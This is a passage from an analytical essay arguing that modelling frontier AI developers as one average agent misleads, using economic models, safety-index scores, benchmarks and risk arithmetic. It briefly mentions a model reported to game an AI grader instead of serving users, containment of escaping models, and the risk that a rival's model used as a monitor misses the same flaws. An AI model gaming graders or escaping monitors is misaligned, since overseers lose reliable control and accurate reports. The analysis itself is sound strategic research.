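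The models' predictions are even closer when the central bank responds to inflation, as real central banks do. If it keeps inflation at exactly zero, output is the same in every model that Debortoli and Galí consider. In effect, the central bank offsets the effect of household differences on output. The models can still differ in interest rates and in how much each household consumes.

Their result depends on the assumptions that differences between households don't affect what the economy can produce and that all firms are alike. When economists let firms differ too, they found two more ways a single representative can mislead.

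### Firms that gain and lose market share

In *The Impact of Trade on Intra-Industry Reallocations and Aggregate Industry Productivity* (2003), Marc Melitz modelled an industry whose firms differ in productivity. His 2002 working paper of the same title explains how such firms can coexist. A firm has to pay a nonrefundable cost to enter the industry before it knows how productive it will be. Exporting costs extra, but the firm decides whether to export after learning its productivity, so only the more productive firms export.

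When a country opens up to trade, the exporters expand and the least productive firms close. This raises the industry's average productivity even if no firm becomes more productive. For example, three firms make 50, 100 and 150 units per worker and employ 30%, 40% and 30% of the industry's workers. Average output per worker is 15 + 40 + 45 = 100. After trade opens, the weakest firm closes and the other two employ 40% and 60% of the workers, so the average rises to 40 + 90 = 130.

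This is a composition effect, a change in a group's average caused by changes in its members' relative weights rather than in the members themselves. An economist who models a single representative firm can explain the rise from 100 to 130 only if trade made that firm more productive. Similarly, a rule that moves customers from a careless AI developer to a careful one could make the industry safer on average without making either company more careful.

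Shifts like this can also have drawbacks that the new average doesn't show. In a comment on Melitz's paper, Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud altered the model slightly so that productivity could keep growing. In their version, freer trade still raised the level of productivity but slowed its growth.

*The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) gives a different reason why size matters. Economists had usually assumed that individual firms' good and bad luck averages out across an economy. If a million firms of equal size each have independent ups and downs of about 12% a year, their total varies by only 12% / √1,000,000 = 0.012%. Economists therefore looked for the causes of booms and recessions in events that affect every firm at once.

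Gabaix showed that this argument fails if firm sizes have a "fat tail", meaning that a few firms are enormous compared with the rest, as they are in practice. If firm i has a share sᵢ of the total and every firm's output varies by σ, then

variation in the total = σ × √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Suppose ten firms' outputs vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 12%. If the firms are the same size, the standard deviation of their total output is about 3.8%. If the largest firm has 40% of the output, the next has 20% and the other eight have 5% each, it is about 5.6%, because the small firms' good years can't cancel out a large firm's bad year. Gabaix estimated that events particular to the 100 largest American firms explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth.

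Modeling a single representative firm hides this too, because any change in the total looks like a change across the whole industry. If the leading AI developer stopped training for six months, someone looking only at the total might conclude that every developer had become more cautious.

### Ten developers instead of a million households

The comparison with AI is weak in an important respect. An economy has millions of households linked by prices. None is large enough to affect the interest rate, and a household deciding how much to save has no reason to watch its neighbour. There are only about ten frontier AI developers, and they watch one another closely. If one announces a powerful new model or a pause, the others may change their plans within days.

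Households in Krusell and Smith's model could summarize everyone else with one number, but an AI developer usually can't. Suppose a leading company has two rivals, one a month behind and the other ten months behind. Their average lag is five and a half months, but the leader can pause for only a month before one of them catches up. If both rivals were five and a half months behind, the average would be the same, but the leader could pause for five and a half months.

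Debortoli and Galí's reassuring result about inflation is also hard to apply to AI. It requires a central bank that keeps adjusting interest rates to offset changes in spending, and no comparable institution adjusts the speed of AI development when one company slows down and another speeds up.

The firms in Melitz's model differ, but they don't react to particular rivals because each is too small for the others to notice. The model can still show how an industry's average changes, but it can't predict whether one AI developer would match another's restraint. Gabaix's argument applies more easily to AI developers, since it needs only a few large firms whose fortunes don't move together.

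Economists also have a practical excuse for modeling a representative household, since nobody can keep track of every one. Alignment strategists lack that excuse because anyone can list ten AI developers. It is harder to find out what each developer would do and how the others would respond, and averaging their positions doesn't solve that problem.

### When one agent will do

The economists' results suggest that one agent can safely represent a group when four conditions roughly hold. This list is inferred from their papers, none of which presents it in this form. A one-agent model can still get a total right when the conditions fail, as in the example with savers and spenders, but confirming that is hard without building the more detailed model.

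- Members' responses are nearly linear and have nearly the same slope. An extra pound, or an extra month of lead, has about the same effect whoever gets it. A few exceptions do little harm if they account for little of the total in question.
- The policy affects every member in about the same way. A limit that binds only the boldest investor or the fastest developer fails this condition.
- Members' weights in the group are stable. The policy doesn't move much market share from some to others, and no member is so large that its own bad luck changes the total.
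- Members don't react strategically to one another. Each responds to prices or rules that it can't influence, and doesn't base its decision on what a particular rival will do next.

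## How far frontier developers differ

Whether frontier AI developers come close to meeting these four conditions depends on how much they differ. Their safety practices are the hardest to compare, because much of what matters happens in private.

### Safety practice

The broadest public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include whether a company runs experiments on how much its AI would help people do harm, and whether employees can safely report their worries. Most of the evidence came from public documents and news reports, and the rest from a questionnaire.

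Seven outside experts then gave the companies grades from A+ (worth 4.3 points) to F (worth 0). Each expert graded only some domains and chose how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. Four of the six domains appear below. "Existential safety" means readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. A safety framework is a company's published account of how it will manage severe risks.

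| Developer | Country | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | C- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D- |
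| xAI | US | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | F |

The nine scores average about 1.27. Only Meta is close to that, so a strategy written for the average developer would in effect be written for Meta. The next nearest company, Z.ai, is 0.39 below the average, and Anthropic is 1.39 above it.

That advice wouldn't suit many of the others. The institute recommends that Meta set up a way to audit its safety framework. Mistral has no framework to audit and first needs to write one. Anthropic has a fairly detailed framework with outside reviews, and the institute wants it to restore its promise to pause, which it has weakened.

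The average can also change when a company joins the group, even if no company's own grade changes. Mistral has no grade from the previous edition, and without Mistral the average would be 1.39 instead of 1.27. The same composition effect occurs in Melitz's model of trade, where companies leave the group instead of joining it.

A company's nationality is a poor guide to its score, even though the companies are subject to different laws. The three failing overall grades went to one company each from the United States, China and Europe. American companies average 1.78 and Chinese companies 0.74, but the American scores range from 0.65 to 2.66, and xAI scored lower than two of the three Chinese companies.

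Having a safety framework doesn't guarantee that a developer scores higher overall either. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. xAI has one, but reviewers found that it named nobody with the authority to act on it, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". Z.ai has no framework but still scored slightly higher overall than xAI.

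Readers have good reason not to take the scores too literally. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, and it organised an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Two of the 37 indicators are whether a company has endorsed that statement and whether it answered the institute's own questionnaire. Outside experts set the grades, but the institute chose both the experts and the indicators.

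Only five companies answered the questionnaire, and they are the five with the highest scores. They average 1.83, while the four that didn't answer average 0.58. Companies that take safety seriously may also be more willing to talk about it, or answering may have given the reviewers more to credit. The institute admits it has trouble telling poor disclosure from poor practice. It also can't check what companies report about themselves, and it couldn't assess how well they protect their models from theft, because companies rarely publish that information.

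A developer's conduct can differ a good deal from its written policies. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. OpenAI has outside experts test its models, but disclosed that they finished testing only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

A company's procedures also don't guarantee a well-behaved model. OpenAI came second in the index, but its newest model struck one experienced commentator as "pretty misaligned", very good at pleasing an AI grader and poor at working out what the user wanted (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

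Small gaps in the index therefore mean very little, and the 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud means nothing. The large gaps are harder to dismiss. Four of the nine companies have published no safety framework, which anyone can confirm without an expert panel.

### Capability

At the end of 2026, the leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series. It is hard to say which company is ahead, or by how much, because the tests measure very different things.

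ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently an AI learns unfamiliar interactive environments. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI did at least as well.

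The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own staff's work and grades the results by hand. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in eleven commercially valuable fields, including chip design and law. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether an AI's change to software is good enough for a real project to accept.

| Test | Anthropic (Fable 5.2) | OpenAI (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
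|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 79% | 70.3% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI | – | 100% | – |
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | about 21% (older GPT-6 Astra) | – |
| Epoch AI's own tasks | 82% | 65% | – |
| GDPx | 16.4% | 19.3% | 10.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% (older GPT-6 Astra) | 41.1% |

Anthropic leads by almost nine points on ARC-AGI-3's standard setup, going by the score for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI scores 100% when it uses software adapted to its own models. The setup can easily affect the score more than the company does. GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted software, EconoTimes reported in October 2026.

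The Remote Labor Index suggests a much bigger lead. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 scores about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. But it also scores about twice as high as Claude Opus 5.5, the cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for most work, so the gap between these two Anthropic models is about as large as the gap between the two companies.

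In October, Epoch AI found the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's new model was 17 points ahead of OpenAI's, though neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. The same two models roughly tie on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many standard benchmarks.

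The ranking can even change with the subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that, within that index, GPT-6 Astra set a record for mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on software, 164 to 167.

On GDPx, OpenAI leads and Google scores little more than half as high. Google does better elsewhere. Its Carbon model beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test of business automation (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Franzen also points out that Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon on FrontierCode, so part of Anthropic's lead there may come from using more computing power per answer. Using more computing power can be expensive. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, against Carbon's 59, but averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable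 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*).

Safety measures also affect these comparisons. Anthropic and OpenAI use filters that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that these filters lower the two companies' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Neon came first in biology, and they think the likely reason is that its rivals' models refuse more often. A strategist who read that result as a measure of ability alone would mistake refusals for a lack of ability.

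Clymer's advice to Magma depends on how many months ahead or behind it is, so a strategist needs to know the gap in months more than in percentages. Converting test scores into months takes some guesswork. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% thirteen months later, doubling about every 3.2 months. A rival with half the leader's score is therefore about three months behind if it follows the same path. On GDPx, the same method would put Anthropic slightly behind OpenAI instead.

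All these scores are for models that the companies have released or let outsiders test, and some companies have better models that they haven't shared. Linford (2026) reported in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that in November a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing. Karnofsky could stipulate Magma's lead, but in late 2026 it isn't clear which real company Magma corresponds to.

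The gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is clearer. On cybersecurity, the best open-weight models score about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a rough estimate of how far China is behind, at least in cybersecurity. No Chinese model on the GDPx leaderboard matched Carbon's 10.9%. China has received about 10% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

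A model half a year behind the frontier can still do damage. Z.ai, which has an F for risk assessment, makes the open-weight model GLM 5.3. Bogaart and her co-authors also describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

### Pace

A company's lead today will grow or shrink if AI speeds up research at some companies more than at others. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published evidence about this in autumn 2026, but they measured different things.

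Anthropic reported the biggest change. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an October securities filing, reported by Infobae, the company said each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

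More code doesn't mean proportionally faster progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed the acceleration at Anthropic in November, and Linford summarised its conclusion as a doubling of the company's pace. That is still a very large effect, but far smaller than a 45-fold increase.

Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed an unusually strong new model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview that The News International reported at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The situation may have changed in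 a few weeks, or the two statements may have used different definitions.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI reported how well its successive models predict unseen text at the first stage of training, but did not estimate AI's contribution. METR calculated that this measure had improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. AI systems doing research may have caused some of the speedup, but so may better human ideas or more chips.

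One of these figures is a share of research work, another is a share of code changes and the third is a rate of improvement in models, so ranking the three companies by them would be a mistake. The figures do make it doubtful that one pace applies to all three.

Assuming that every developer moves at the average pace can hide large changes in the gap between them. Suppose a leader is six months' worth of progress ahead of its only rival, measured at last year's pace. If AI doubles only the leader's pace, the gap six months later is 6 + 12 − 6 = 12 months' worth. If AI doubles only the rival's pace, the gap is 6 + 6 − 12 = 0. A model that gave both companies the average pace would predict no change in either case, since 6 + 9 − 9 = 6.

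### Business incentives

How much a developer will give up for safety depends partly on what a delay would cost it. OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money by selling access to their models, so a late release means lost sales. OpenAI also has to keep investors confident because it is losing money. The Next Web reported in November that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

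Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits but doesn't oblige the company to slow down. The index's reviewers gave Anthropic a B for governance and OpenAI a C, and recommended that OpenAI's leaders lose the power to override its safety advisers.

Google and Meta get most of their income from advertising, which could in principle support an AI division through a long delay. They have less room for this than they used to, because spending on data centres has pushed both Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow, as The Next Web reported in October. Advertising income also doesn't make a company careful. Meta scores 1.32, while Anthropic, which has no advertising income, scores 2.66.

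Google also profits from its rivals. It designs AI chips and rents out computing power, and customers can buy Claude Fable 5.2 through Google Cloud, among other services, as Franzen notes. If Anthropic's models overtake Google's, Google loses some customers as a developer but gains some as a supplier. A limit on the total computing power used for AI could hurt Google in both roles, while it would hurt Anthropic only as a developer.

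A cloud business can also make it worthwhile to give models away. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its models, and users may rent Alibaba's computers to run them. But in November it launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has had less need to earn money quickly. A strategist who assumes that every developer wants to sell as much model access as possible will misjudge both companies.

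The choice between open and closed weights also determines whether a developer can withdraw a model after release. When the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, days after its release, Anthropic could cut off access because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Z.ai can't do that with a model people have already downloaded, even if it discovers a serious danger.

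Frontier developers differ less on military work than they used to. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. The developers still differ in the terms they accept. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, while xAI has committed to military deployment "without ideological constraints". Reviewers still criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school.

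A company with military customers may disappoint a government that wants the most capable system available if it slows down. Chinese developers could face similar pressure, although less is known about their position. American officials accuse Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai of supporting China's military, which Alibaba and Z.ai deny.

### Do the differences move together?

More careful developers tend to be more capable. The three companies with the highest safety scores also rank in the top three on GDPx, counting each company's best model. Their safety scores average 2.32, compared with 0.75 for the other six. If this pattern lasts, the companies closest to building dangerous systems will also be the most prepared for them.

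The pattern is less reassuring once we ask why it exists. Rich companies can afford both better models and more safety researchers. The index also gives credit for published safety research, which a small company may not have the staff to produce. And companies with stronger models may be careful because their models pose more risk. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model after the model found thousands of unknown software flaws. Mistral hasn't had to make that decision, so we can't infer much from its score about what it would do with a model like Mythos. It might become more careful as it caught up, or it might release the model anyway.

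The order among the leaders isn't reliable, either. Anthropic comes first for safety and OpenAI first on GDPx, but Anthropic leads on several other tests. Companies' positions also change over time. In about half a year, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the safety index while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

A developer behind the frontier can also give up some capability for safety. Moonshot, a Chinese company that the index doesn't cover, makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which led the open-weight models in early December. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data, and that its score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. This is only one precaution, and the model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33%. But a strategist who knew only that Moonshot was Chinese, trailed the leaders and published its weights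 would probably not have predicted that it would take this precaution.

The combination of traits matters because a careful company in the lead can take longer over testing and still be the first to release a powerful system, while an equally careful company well behind may have no effect on what happens at the front. Averaging each trait separately hides whether the careful companies are the ones in the lead.

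Suppose, very crudely, that the danger from a developer is its capability multiplied by its carelessness. In one industry, the stronger company has a capability of 10 and a carelessness of 1, while the weaker one has a capability of 4 and a carelessness of 3. The total danger is 10 × 1 + 4 × 3 = 22. In another industry, the carelessness scores are swapped, so the total is 10 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 34. Average capability is 7 and average carelessness is 2 in both industries, so a strategist who modelled two average companies would get 2 × 7 × 2 = 28 for each. That overestimates the danger in the first industry and underestimates it in the second.

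## How the risks of several developers add up

Adding up the dangers from different companies doesn't quite work for probabilities. Two developers that each have a 60% chance of causing a catastrophe can't have a 120% chance between them. The usual method is to work out the chance that nobody causes a catastrophe and subtract it from 1. If developer i has a probability pᵢ of causing one over some period, and the developers' failures are independent, then for N developers

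chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

Nobody knows these probabilities for real companies, so the numbers in the examples that follow are only illustrations.

A developer usually takes on risk one decision at a time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that much of the risk could come from a few "go/no-go decisions", such as whether to start a large training run or deploy a model. By deploying a system, for example, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the risk that somebody uses its instructions to acquire a biological weapon. If five companies each make ten such decisions a year, together they add about 0.5% that year, fifty times what any of them accepted in a single decision.

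### When the average risk is enough

If three developers each have an independent 10% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is 27%. A strategist who studied one representative developer and judged 10% just tolerable would therefore be accepting almost three times that risk. To keep the total at 10%, each developer would have to reduce its own risk to about 3.5%. This mistake is easy to correct by accounting for the number of developers.

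Differences between the developers have little effect on this total if the average risk stays the same. When all three have a risk of 10%, the total is 27%. When two have a risk of 2% and the third has a risk of 26%, the total is 29%. With smaller risks, the gap almost disappears. Dividing every risk by ten gives a total of 2.97% for the equal group and 2.99% for the unequal one.

But the average is a poor guide to where a regulator should act. In the equal group, making any one developer perfectly safe reduces the total from 27% to 19%. In the unequal group, making the most dangerous developer perfectly safe reduces it from 29% to 4%, while doing the same for one of the others reduces it only to 27%.

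The average risk also doesn't determine the combined risk if the failures aren't independent. Suppose all three developers rely on the same alignment method, which has a hidden flaw of unknown severity. Each developer's other precautions can handle a flaw up to some severity. Any flaw too severe for a careful developer's precautions will also be too severe for a careless one's, so the chance of at least one catastrophe equals the largest individual risk.

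| Individual risks | Failures never coincide | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10% | 30% | 27% | 10% |
| 2%, 2%, 26% | 30% | 29% | 26% |

For the equal group, a shared flaw lowers the chance that at least one developer fails from 27% to 10%, but raises the chance that all three fail together from 0.1% to 10%. Recovery is probably much harder if every leading developer has lost control of its AI at once.

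Some evidence suggests that AI models from different companies share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. On one leaderboard, when both models were wrong, they chose the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If dangerous flaws follow the same pattern, the leading companies are the most likely to fail together.

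*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures may explain them. The correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unforeseeable surprise counts as the same error for all three. Two forecasters who correctly gave every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors. The paper also found signs that some of the answers had leaked into the training data.

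Wrong answers on a test are very different from a catastrophe, so this evidence doesn't show which column of the table is closest to the truth. It does give developers a reason to be careful about using one another's models as safeguards. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that layers of defence are reliable only if they fail under different conditions. If a company uses a rival's model to monitor its own, both models may miss the same thing.

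### The same effort, spread unevenly

Strategists can rarely observe a developer's risk, so they often look at what it puts into safety, such as staff, money or months of testing. Averages are much less reliable here. Suppose a developer that makes s units of safety effort has a risk of

p = 0.4 × e^(−s/5)

With no effort the risk is 40%, and each additional 3.5 units of effort or so halves it. The early units remove much more risk than the later ones, which seems realistic if developers take the easiest and most effective precautions first.

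| Safety effort | Average effort | Individual risks | Average risk | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 14.7%, 14.7%, 14.7% | 14.7% | 38% |
| 1, 1, 13 | 5 | 32.7%, 32.7%, 3.0% | 22.8% | 56% |

Both groups make 15 units of effort, but the unequal group is far more dangerous. The very careful developer's last few units hardly helped because it had already used up most of the ways to reduce its risk. One unit less would raise its risk by 0.7 percentage points, while one unit more from a careless developer would lower that developer's risk by 5.9 points.

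This is an example of Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. It applies to any convex curve, meaning one that never rises above the straight line between two of its points. The curve for risk is convex because it falls steeply at first and then flattens out. For such a curve, the average of the results is at least as large as the result for the average:

(risk at 1 + risk at 1 + risk at 13) / 3 = 22.8%, but risk at 5 = 14.7%

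The risk at average effort would equal the average risk if every unit of effort removed the same amount of risk. A similar near-linearity made average wealth such a good predictor in Krusell and Smith's economy. The strategist's error comes almost entirely from averaging effort instead of risk. Three developers at the true average risk of 22.8% would have a total risk of 54%, close to the correct 56%.

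The result depends on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured for AI developers. Suppose safety effort achieves nothing until a developer has put in 10 units, perhaps because a half-finished security system keeps nobody out, and follows the same curve after that. Then three developers putting in 5 units each have a total risk of 78%. If they put in 1, 1 and 13 units instead, the total risk is 65%, so in this case it is better for one developer to make most of the effort.

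*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), an economic model of AI firms, assumes a curve that bends the other way. Its hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has occurred yet, grows with the distance by which capability exceeds what is safe, but each further step adds no more danger than the last. The model applies this curve only to the leader. If every developer had its own hazard equal to the square root of its distance, three developers at a distance of 4 would have a total hazard of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while three at distances of 1, 1 and 10 would have a total of about 1 + 1 + 3.2 = 5.2. Both groups average a distance of 4, but here the unequal group is safer.

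### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A developer can also protect people from other developers' mistakes, for instance by publishing a method those developers can use. Protection from an AI catastrophe is what economists call a public good, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed to it, and one person's benefit doesn't reduce anyone else's. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest counts, as when many people try for a single prize that would benefit them all.

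Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three ways that builders' efforts can combine. If the builders all strengthen one wall, their efforts sum. If attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, the laziest builder determines whether the city is safe. If there are several walls, one behind another, only the highest matters.

| Rule | Efforts of 5, 5, 5 | Efforts of 1, 1, 13 |
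|---|---|---|
| Sum | 15 | 15 |
| Weakest link | 5 | 1 |
| Best shot | 5 | 13 |

A strategist who models three unequal developers as three average ones gets their total right, but overestimates how well the group will do on weakest-link tasks, where the result depends on the worst developer, and underestimates how well it will do on best-shot tasks, where the result depends on the best one.

Containing one's own AI is close to a weakest-link task. Each developer has to stop its models from escaping or attacking outside systems, and excellent containment at one company doesn't contain another company's model. The task is only close to weakest-link because two careless developers are more dangerous than one. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) treats Hirshleifer's two rules as extremes and uses "weaker-link" and "better-shot" for the wider range of cases that includes them.

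How much a developer's security against weight theft matters depends on how capable its models are compared with other developers'. If three companies have equally good models, a thief can steal from whichever has the worst security. If one company is far ahead, its rivals' security hardly affects whether a thief can get the best model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other developers can't keep that level of capability from anyone by guarding similar models.

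Publishing a safety method is a best-shot task, since everyone can use the best method anybody discovers. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that software behaves as specified. But a published method protects nobody until developers adopt it, and adoption is closer to a weakest-link task. Blomquist and colleagues classify basic safety monitoring as weakest-link work, needed wherever people develop or deploy AI. They think standards for assessing safety require contributions from many parties.

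Free-riding, or relying on other people's contributions, is more tempting under the best-shot rule because a developer can wait for somebody else to find the method. Under the weakest-link rule, a developer that does less than the others immediately makes everyone less safe, including itself. Hirshleifer therefore expected too little of a public good under either rule, but a milder shortage under the weakest-link rule. He thought this could explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their part. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the same pattern in experiments.

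AI developers may need help with weakest-link tasks. Varian shows that any number of parties with the same costs and benefits can reach the socially best level of reliability on their own. But when their costs differ, the party with the highest cost relative to its benefit stops first, and the others have no reason to do more.

Suppose a system is reliable with probability 1 − e^(−x), where x is the lowest effort made by any of three developers. Each developer values success at 1, and a unit of effort costs each of them 0.1. They all stop at a reliability of 90%, where more effort would no longer be worth its cost, and this is also the best level for the group. If the costs are instead 0.05, 0.05 and 0.2, the average cost and the best level for the group stay the same. But the developer with the cost of 0.2 stops at 80%, and the others stop there too because extra effort from them alone would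 not improve reliability. A strategist who modelled three identical developers would miss this shortfall. Varian's solution is a legal standard of due care, with liability for anyone who falls below it and causes a failure.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Careful developers can still do harm if any one of them can act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of people who all want what is best for everyone. Any of them can take an action that would affect the whole world, and each estimates its value with some random error. If everyone acts on their own estimate, the action goes ahead whenever the most optimistic person thinks it is worthwhile. The larger the group, the more likely it is that somebody badly overestimates the value.

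If the true value is V and F(d) is the probability that a person's error is no greater than d, then

chance that at least one of N acts = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose the action is publishing the weights of a powerful AI model, and its true value is −1, so nobody should do it. Each developer's estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer has a 16% chance of thinking publication worthwhile. If five developers could each publish an equivalent model, there is a 58% chance that at least one will. The average of their five estimates would be above zero only about 1% of the time, so a strategist who modelled the average opinion would hardly worry about publication.

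Bostrom and colleagues assume that nobody is selfish or biased, but real developers may profit from a release. If each expects a private gain worth 0.5 and adds it to its estimate of the release's value, the chance that at least one of the five publishes rises to 84%. Without any private gain, the chance falls back to 16% if all five rely on the same evidence and make exactly the same error.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies.

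- The members can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This may not settle the disagreement, and sometimes sharing the information is itself the dangerous act.
- Each member can allow for the curse. Its decision matters only if nobody else is going to act, and in that case everyone else has probably judged the action harmful, which is a reason to doubt its own optimism. In one version of the model, a member of a pair should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and a member of a group of four only if it is above 1.
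- The members can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to the group, by following existing laws or holding a majority vote. With five developers and a true value of −1, a majority would wrongly vote to publish only about 3% of the time.

Bostrom and colleagues note that limiting a vote to those able to act excludes anyone who thought the action was a bad idea and so never developed the ability to take it. A vote among frontier developers would similarly leave out companies that stayed away from the frontier because they thought it was too dangerous.

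*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the same model, argues that the curse mainly affects people who act naively on their impressions. In its example, 15 people each have an impression that is right 75% of the time, and good and bad outcomes are equally likely and equally important. If they all act on their impressions, a harmful action is 99% likely to go ahead. Rational people would act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time, reducing that chance to about 43%. This is still far above the roughly 2% chance under a majority vote.

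Critics object that the lone actor is sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War even though most others with access presumably thought nobody should. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. It argues that people already face plenty of pressure to conform, and it favors arguments about specific harms over a general warning against acting alone.

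Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successes better than failures, and that acting alone may have been useful in the past because societies were too deferential. A commenter on the critical essay adds that many of these dissidents faced opponents with different values, whereas the curse concerns people who share a goal but disagree about how to achieve it.

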